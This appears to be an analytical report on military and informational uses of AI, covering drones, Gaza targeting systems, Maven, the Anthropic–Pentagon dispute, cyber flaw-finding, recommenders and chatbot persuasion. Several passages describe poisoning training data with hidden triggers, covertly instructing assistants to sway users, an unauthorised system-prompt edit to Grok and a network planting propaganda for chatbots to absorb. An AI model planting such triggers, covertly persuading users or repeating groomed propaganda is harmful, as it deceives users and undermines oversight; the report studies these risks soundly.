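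If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, or nearly seven at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. The effect on cost depends on the price of the guidance. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company Auterion nearly $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, according to Reuters, or about $1,500 each. If a basic drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. With the kit, the drone costs $2,000, and at 75 percent each hit costs about $2,700. The saving is modest, but pilots fly far fewer missions for the same result. A guidance module costing only $100 would cut the cost per hit to $800.

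Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Both armies fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, though the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

Weaker forces can copy this kind of AI quickly. A small tracking model runs on a cheap computer that hobbyists and factories already buy, and much of the software for recognising objects is free. Combat supplies the training footage, and an army can also learn from enemy drones that fail to explode. The software changes the pilot's job little, so by Horowitz's theory it should spread fast. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself, contained a computer built around an American Nvidia chip, despite export controls.

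A weaker country can copy the software cheaply but may still lack the factories to build a million drones, or the pilots and repair crews to use them. Even so, a few hundred guided drones can make a stronger army's tanks and supply lorries much harder to protect.

### Target recommendation in Gaza

Israel's military has used software to recommend targets in Gaza, a more contentious use than steering towards a target a person has already chosen. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that such a system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting. The military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

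*'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, +972 Magazine, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a second system, Lavender. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score for how closely they resembled those members. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the military approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

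The Israel Defense Forces disputed this account. They said they don't use an AI system that identifies terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on both what the software was and what the analysts did. Outsiders can't determine which is right without the list, the scores and the record of each check.

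If the officers' figure of 10 percent is right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. The share of errors on such a list could also be much higher than a system's apparent accuracy suggests, because militants are a small part of the population. In a hypothetical population of 2 million with 30,000 militants, a system that finds 90 percent of the militants marks 27,000 of them. If it also wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else, that adds 19,700 people, so 42 percent of the names on the list are wrong. Commanders who want a longer list can lower the score needed to put someone on it, but this will usually raise the share of errors.

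A human check catches these errors only if the person has the time, information and willingness to disagree. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz explained automation bias, in which people trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They might treat a system that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent of the time. In research with Lauren Kahn, he found the bias most likely among people who knew a little about AI. Those who knew nothing tended to distrust it, and those who knew a lot judged it more accurately. The danger also grows as systems improve, because many people will stop questioning software that is right nine times out of ten, but not software that is right only half the time.

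### General models in a headquarters

Maven began as an image-recognition project and is now mainly a platform, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. The software company Palantir runs it. Adding a language model lets an analyst ask a question in ordinary words. Software finds the relevant stored reports and passes them to the model, which sorts, translates or summarises them. The same model can compare possible plans, or use maintenance records to estimate which spare parts a unit will run out of.

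The largest published claim for Maven is that it helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the claim to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The figure shows how large the campaign was, but not how much of its pace was due to AI, how many of the targets were the right ones, or whether hitting them advanced the war's aims. Stanley also did not separate the contribution of the language models from that of Maven's older software.

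A 2025 U.S. Air Force experiment, DASH-2, compared officers and software more directly by having each work out responses to the same kinds of tactical problem. According to the Air Force, the software was about 90 percent faster, and the best machine-generated plans were 97 percent viable, compared with 48 percent for the human plans. But companies had built the tools for this task, and the 97 percent figure describes the best of them. The experiment is good evidence that software can help with planning, but weaker evidence that a general chatbot would do as well.

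Stanley was more modest about logistics, telling the same conference that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses but had underestimated how long wars last and still could not connect its supply data from the factory to the front. He wants to know today what the military would need for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. A language model can help read and match those records, but it can't fill in stock figures that nobody entered.

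Running such models in secret is also expensive. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference that the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. He was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned, contractor-run data centres. A drone's tracking software runs on one small onboard computer, whereas a general model needs data centres that an army has to build, power and defend.

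Narrow systems will still be used for some tasks. Horowitz pointed out that a model like ChatGPT or Claude, trained on internet data, would not detect a missile launch any faster, because that task needs specialised data.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Two years later it was trying to remove Claude from all its systems while still using the model in a war. The dispute is the clearest case so far of a military depending on a private company's general-purpose AI.

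The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest record of the facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

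In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

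On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that, if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with sabotage by adversaries in mind. He also raised the opposite possibility, that he would declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. A memorandum of 5 March gave the armed forces 180 days to remove Claude.

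Meanwhile, as Segal notes, the military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude analysed intelligence data through Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials were still moving classified work to other models and had started to deploy versions of frontier models tuned for military use. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The South Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, said that the Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because it was part of several systems, and that Google, xAI and OpenAI had taken on more of the work.

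Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under two procurement laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. It also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on, though it stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on a designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that it was the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as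 ongoing in mid-November.

The Pentagon's technical argument was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The California court found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon has installed a model on its own systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeals hearing, however, two judges treated the opacity of such models as a reason for caution. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Gregory Katsas, worrying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

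The stronger argument for the government concerns future access. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier which can withhold or place conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. A model on a military server keeps working but doesn't improve, and frontier models go out of date within months, so an army needs the supplier's continued agreement to get the next version. The same reasoning counts against relying on any single supplier, whatever its terms.

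American officials could turn to other American suppliers, but most countries would have to find a replacement abroad. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. An American company had changed what a foreign intelligence service could do, without any decision by the American government.

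### Should commercial models help choose targets?

In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) oppose any use of commercial foundation models in targeting. They argue that the debate about dangerous AI has focused on whether a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armies already use AI for surveillance and finding targets, where mistakes kill civilians.

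Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models create two security risks. First, the models learn from public data that includes personal information about millions of people. Developers can't reliably remove that information or prevent it from contributing to surveillance and targeting, so anyone who obtains a model also obtains some of that ability. Second, commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack a military system, such as planting misleading material on websites that developers will later collect for training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that $60 would have been enough to tamper with 0.01 percent of some widely used training sets. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models.

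Defenders of military AI reply that it should be compared with the people who did the job before. Horowitz asks how good they were, since a tired analyst who has stared at a screen all night makes mistakes too. Pentagon policy also requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the California court's order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations, and compare its answers with people's. The installed model doesn't change, so officers use the same version that passed the tests.

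Testing answers part of the objection. It can show how often a model misreads a certain type of report, but someone who plants a hidden flaw will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Requiring "human judgment" also adds little protection if the person has only 20 seconds to decide. The critics and at least one supplier agree about lethal autonomy: Anthropic refused that use partly because its model was not reliable enough. They disagree about every use short of that, and those uses are hard to separate from lethal autonomy in practice. A model that ranks intelligence reports doesn't choose a target, but if an officer reads only the top ten reports, the ranking limits which targets the officer can choose.

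Complete insulation would also require a separate line of military models, trained on secure computers that the Pentagon already says it lacks. These models would probably be worse than the commercial ones. A more realistic compromise would keep commercial models out of decisions about individual targets and allow them in supply, translation and administration, where people have time to find and correct mistakes.

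### General models in China's forces

Much less is public about how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use AI in operations. Research papers and procurement notices show interest and spending, but seldom what works. Reuters (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, described one early project. Researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model from the American company Meta on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and support decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban once the researchers had the weights.

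China has since produced strong open-weight models. Reuters (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, found about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that named the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using a DeepSeek model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take conventional planners 48 hours. That would be 3,600 times faster, but it doesn't establish that the assessments would help a commander in a real battle.

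Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China has spent a decade moving technologies such as AI more quickly from civilian firms to the PLA, as Segal describes. Cole McFaul and colleagues (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies led, but many private companies and universities also won contracts. A Chinese developer would have far less freedom than Anthropic to refuse the armed forces and sue them. The PLA may therefore face less uncertainty about access. But it would also lose a source of unwelcome advice, because a supplier that can't refuse has less reason to say its product isn't ready.

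### One skill for attack and defence

A narrow cyber tool, such as a program that sorts files into safe and malicious, helps only the defender. A general model that reads and writes code well can help both sides, because it can search a program for mistakes that would let an outsider take control of it. Most of the difficult work of finding such a mistake is the same whether the aim is to fix it or to use it in an attack.

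Anthropic's models can be used for both cyber attack and defense. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and in April 2026 the company announced that it would deploy a newer model, Mythos, to help secure important software. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos that month, even though Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk to national security. The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones.

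In October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). AI helped the defenders first, but word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with similar models would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). Within five days attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

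A simple calculation shows why speed worried people. Suppose the number of unprotected servers halves every five days after a fix comes out. If attackers need ten days to work out an attack, a quarter of the servers are still exposed by then. If AI cuts that time to one day, 87 percent are still exposed. To bring that back to a quarter, owners would have to install fixes ten times as fast, which is hard for a hospital or ministry that must test each update first. Finding flaws sooner helps countries whose organisations can repair their systems quickly, but it may leave slower ones worse off.

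Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is harder to repair. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, told the U.S. government first, and are withholding the details. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns methods in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

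Replacing a cryptographic method means changing every device and program that uses it, and the new method can't protect old messages. A spy agency that has recorded another country's encrypted traffic for years could read whatever it has stored if the old method became practical to break. An intelligence service can therefore also use the defender's warning to learn what kinds of recordings may be worth keeping.

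Two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that others will too. Any advantage from the secret would then be temporary, and governments have good reason to change methods before a rival's model finds the same weaknesses. For now, the United States and the allies it chose to brief have an advantage because they learned of the discovery before other governments.

### From one task to a whole force

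Fitting final-approach guidance to 10,000 drones improves those drones but doesn't change how the army's supply clerks work. A general model has no such natural limit. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a plan to give Maven to thousands of users at five American commands. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The following month, the Marine Corps widened access across the whole service, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

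Maven has gained uses as well as users. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and now helps with logistics, readiness and budgets as well as targeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). This homogenization within a single military means that one successful intrusion or one dispute with a supplier can affect every office that uses it at once.

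Civilian and military AI are also becoming harder to tell apart. Pruet and colleagues observe that specialised functions are giving way to more general systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to Gemini on its department-wide portal in August 2026. These systems are related to the chatbots that students use for homework. A rival can count missile launchers from a satellite, but it can't tell from outside a data centre whether the computers are being used to write advertisements or plan an air campaign, and that use could change in an afternoon.

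## What does each tier change in the information people receive?

Narrow recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see, generative models make new content cheap to produce, and foundation models used as assistants answer people's questions directly. The best evidence of a political effect in everyday use is for recommenders. Generated fakes have had little measurable effect on elections so far. Many people change their minds in experiments that pay them to discuss politics with chatbots, but far fewer do when they use chatbots for ordinary tasks. Researchers have found national bias in assistants' answers but know little about how it affects users' opinions.

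### Recommenders and the order of the feed

A recommender is narrow because it does one job. It predicts how a user will react to each available post, then sorts the posts by a score. A simple version is

score = *w*₁·*p*(like) + *w*₂·*p*(reply),

where the platform's engineers choose the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Suppose a calm news report has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while an angry post has chances of 2 and 3 percent. If both weights are 1, the report ranks first, by 0.06 to 0.05. If the engineers raise the weight on replies to 10, the angry post ranks first, by 0.32 to 0.15. Nobody has written or deleted anything, and users can't see that the weights have changed.

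This is why governments worry about who owns a platform. American officials feared that China could meddle in American politics through the recommender of TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required a sale or a ban. Under the resulting deal, ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent of the American business, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX hold 15 percent each (Fortune, 2026). New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that ByteDance still owns the algorithm, which the new company will retrain on Americans' data. The law professor Anupam Chander told the station that the law had effectively let the president choose the buyers, so the company now has to show that it isn't biased in his favour.

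Researchers audit platforms for such bias by creating accounts, having them watch certain videos and recording what the platform recommends next. One audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), found a skew with little obvious benefit to China. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a large study of YouTube's short videos on the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election, in which the recommendations quickly moved users to entertainment. YouTube is American, so the most likely reason is that entertainment holds people's attention. But a government that wanted people to forget about a dispute could steer them to entertainment in the same way. An audit can measure a skew in recommendations, but not whether anyone intended it or whether it changed any opinions.

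Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also moved towards Republican policy priorities, though not towards the party itself. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users kept following conservative activists whom the algorithm had recommended.

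This asymmetry may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect, since it only switched the algorithm off. The Zelensky result comes from about 1,150 people and has a wide margin of error, from 1.8 to 13 points. Still, an American company's feed shifted American opinion about a foreign war, and a government that controls a feed could try to do the same on purpose. Not every recommender has such effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found little change in experiments that recommended slanted YouTube videos on gun policy and the minimum wage.

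The most consequential dispute over a recommender was in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote after the intelligence services released documents describing coordinated accounts and blaming a state actor. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop then reported that tax investigators had found that a party in the governing coalition had paid for one of the online campaigns, which ended up promoting Georgescu. Nobody knows how many votes the videos changed. The case shows that a court can annul an election on suspicion of foreign manipulation before anyone has established who was responsible.

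### Generated content and the limits of cheapness

Researchers found little evidence that generative AI flooded voters with convincing lies in 2024, although many commentators had expected this before that year's elections in dozens of countries. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content around that summer's British, French and EU elections, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). The News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US presidential race, and 6 percent of them involved generative AI. Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that traditional sources of influence had mattered far more than generative AI.

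Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, including cases where candidates translated their own speeches. Most of the deceptive content could have been replicated without AI at little cost. They argue that generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce but does not make it cheaper to get people to look at it, which is the hard part of an influence campaign.

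Making fakes more realistic than those of 2024 may not make them work. In an experiment described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, faked videos convinced over 40 percent of a representative American sample that a scandal had happened, but so did the same story as a headline or an audio recording. If a written sentence deceives as many people as a video, a more realistic video adds little.

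KSL's more recent *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on research at Utah Valley University. Real political videos usually change few minds, so equally persuasive deepfakes would usually change few too. Deepfakes are still dangerous because a forger can choose what the candidate says. Utah Valley University (2026) acknowledges that their effect on elections is widely debated, partly because candidates who lose blame deepfakes and those who benefit play them down. Some of the most visible recent examples are also domestic. For instance, the Senate Republicans' official X account posted an AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, reading out old tweets.

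### What state operations have achieved

AI developers can see some foreign operations directly because the operators use the developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic rate what they find on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay in one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a policy response or violence. The cases below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

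| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Reach that investigators observed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian network Rybar | Posts and comments in several languages | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for similar posts | High 3 |
| Pro-Russian campaign in Africa | Articles and Facebook posts | Articles in African news outlets, but few followers on Facebook | Low 4 |
| "International Burke Institute", promoted from Russia | Posts advertising a supposed think tank | Few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
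| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | Voter targeting, about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | No evidence of a genuine audience | 2 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Campaign plans, invented personas, posts in six languages | Spread by channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels and platforms | 3 |

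The Rybar case is almost an experiment on how distribution affects reach. An operator generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

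Generative AI seems to help established propaganda services more than newcomers, because state media already have an audience. Anthropic found staff and contractors of Russian state outlets using Claude to write articles, captions and voiceover scripts, some of which appeared on Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Claude let one employee do much more work, but the outlets distributed that work through channels they had built over many years.

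Money and staff don't guarantee an audience either. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. With those models, the campaign didn't depend on an American company's cooperation. Yet no video that OpenAI found from the campaign had more than four views.

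AI also makes operations harder to trace. The Burke Institute's website described Germany's former government as the "Svetofor coalition", because a translation program had failed to translate the Russian word for "traffic light". A good language model would not make that mistake, and the operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But when operators use a company's model, the company has a record of their prompts, and such records led investigators to several of these operations. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record.

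These reports are incomplete because each company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish, and undetected operations don't appear. The ratings measure how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it. Some campaigns may also have aims other than mass persuasion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. Such a campaign could matter if it delayed a few data centres, even if national opinion didn't change.

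### How persuasive is a conversation?

Unlike a post, which makes the same argument to everyone, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in the previous two elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

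Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or a frontier model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The results below are differences, in points on that scale, from people who chatted about something non-political.

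| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The reason seems to be volume. AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false. This helps propagandists, because inventing a claim takes less work than finding a true one.

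In a separate test, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

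All these participants had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This continued for eight weeks, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

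The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question index showed a slight effect. Other participants used the unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue about basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Rarity only partly explains the result, because participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings saw more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Participants also rated the covert assistant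 as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

A small shift among many voters can change more votes than a large shift among few. Suppose that in a hypothetical election, 3 million voters use an assistant that covertly favours one side. A 1-point shift among them amounts to 30,000 votes. If a foreign government can draw 50,000 people into an open conversation, a 21-point shift amounts to only 10,500. However, the true effect of the covert campaign may be smaller than 1 point, and the foreign government would first have to control a popular assistant.

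Neither experiment tested persuasion by a foreign government. Hackenburg and colleagues show what a state's chatbot might achieve once a stranger has agreed to talk for a quarter of an hour, but not how it would get people to start or what would happen if a rival's chatbot argued the other side. Velez and colleagues come closer to testing a state's secret control of an assistant, but they tested one domestic policy, changed only the assistant's instructions and kept its arguments restrained. A state that controlled the assistant's training could do more. In an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people, researchers found that developers can fine-tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Poorer governments could therefore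 afford a persuasive chatbot, though they might not be able to get people to use it.

### Assistants with a national point of view

People rarely ask an assistant about politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and nearly 6 percent touched on politics or social issues. But when someone asks who owns a disputed island, the user has requested the assistant's view, so the assistant doesn't have to bring it up unprompted. Neither persuasion experiment measured the effect of a slanted answer to a direct question.

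Some national bias comes unintentionally from the training data. Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch (2024), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked language models about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. The answers often changed with the language, so people in rival countries could each receive support for their own country's claim. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had models describe thousands of political figures and judge how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models described different figures favourably, as did the same model when used in English and in Chinese.

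Other bias is deliberate. Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when the questions were in English, so training partly on the censored Chinese internet can't fully explain the difference.

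A model can slant an answer without refusing to give one. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, and it chose which narratives to count, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's. Users can see a refusal, but a fluent answer that leaves out a massacre or a border claim gives them no reason to look elsewhere. Such omissions matter more as Chinese open-weight models spread.

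Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A country that adopts a foreign open-weight model can therefore correct any biases it has the staff to find. It can't do this with a foreign assistant that it reaches over the internet.

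Owners can manipulate American assistants too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. One edit had changed what a widely used assistant told people about a foreign country. The change was clumsy enough that users noticed within a day, but Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect subtler changes by regularly asking the same questions.

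### Planting material for chatbots to find

A government that doesn't control an AI assistant can still try to influence the material that assistants learn from. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, warned that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda might be doing this, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming". The network publishes millions of articles a year in many languages but attracts few human readers, so the group suspected that the articles were meant to be collected by programs that gather text for AI.

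NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea the following month by asking ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. But in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5 percent of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

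The choice of questions explains much of the difference. NewsGuard built its test around claims it already knew to be false and included prompts that a person trying to spread them might use. Alyukov and colleagues found that Pravda sites appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered, a gap called a data void. An assistant that searches the web and finds only propaganda on a subject may use that propaganda, even if nobody has tampered with the model's training.

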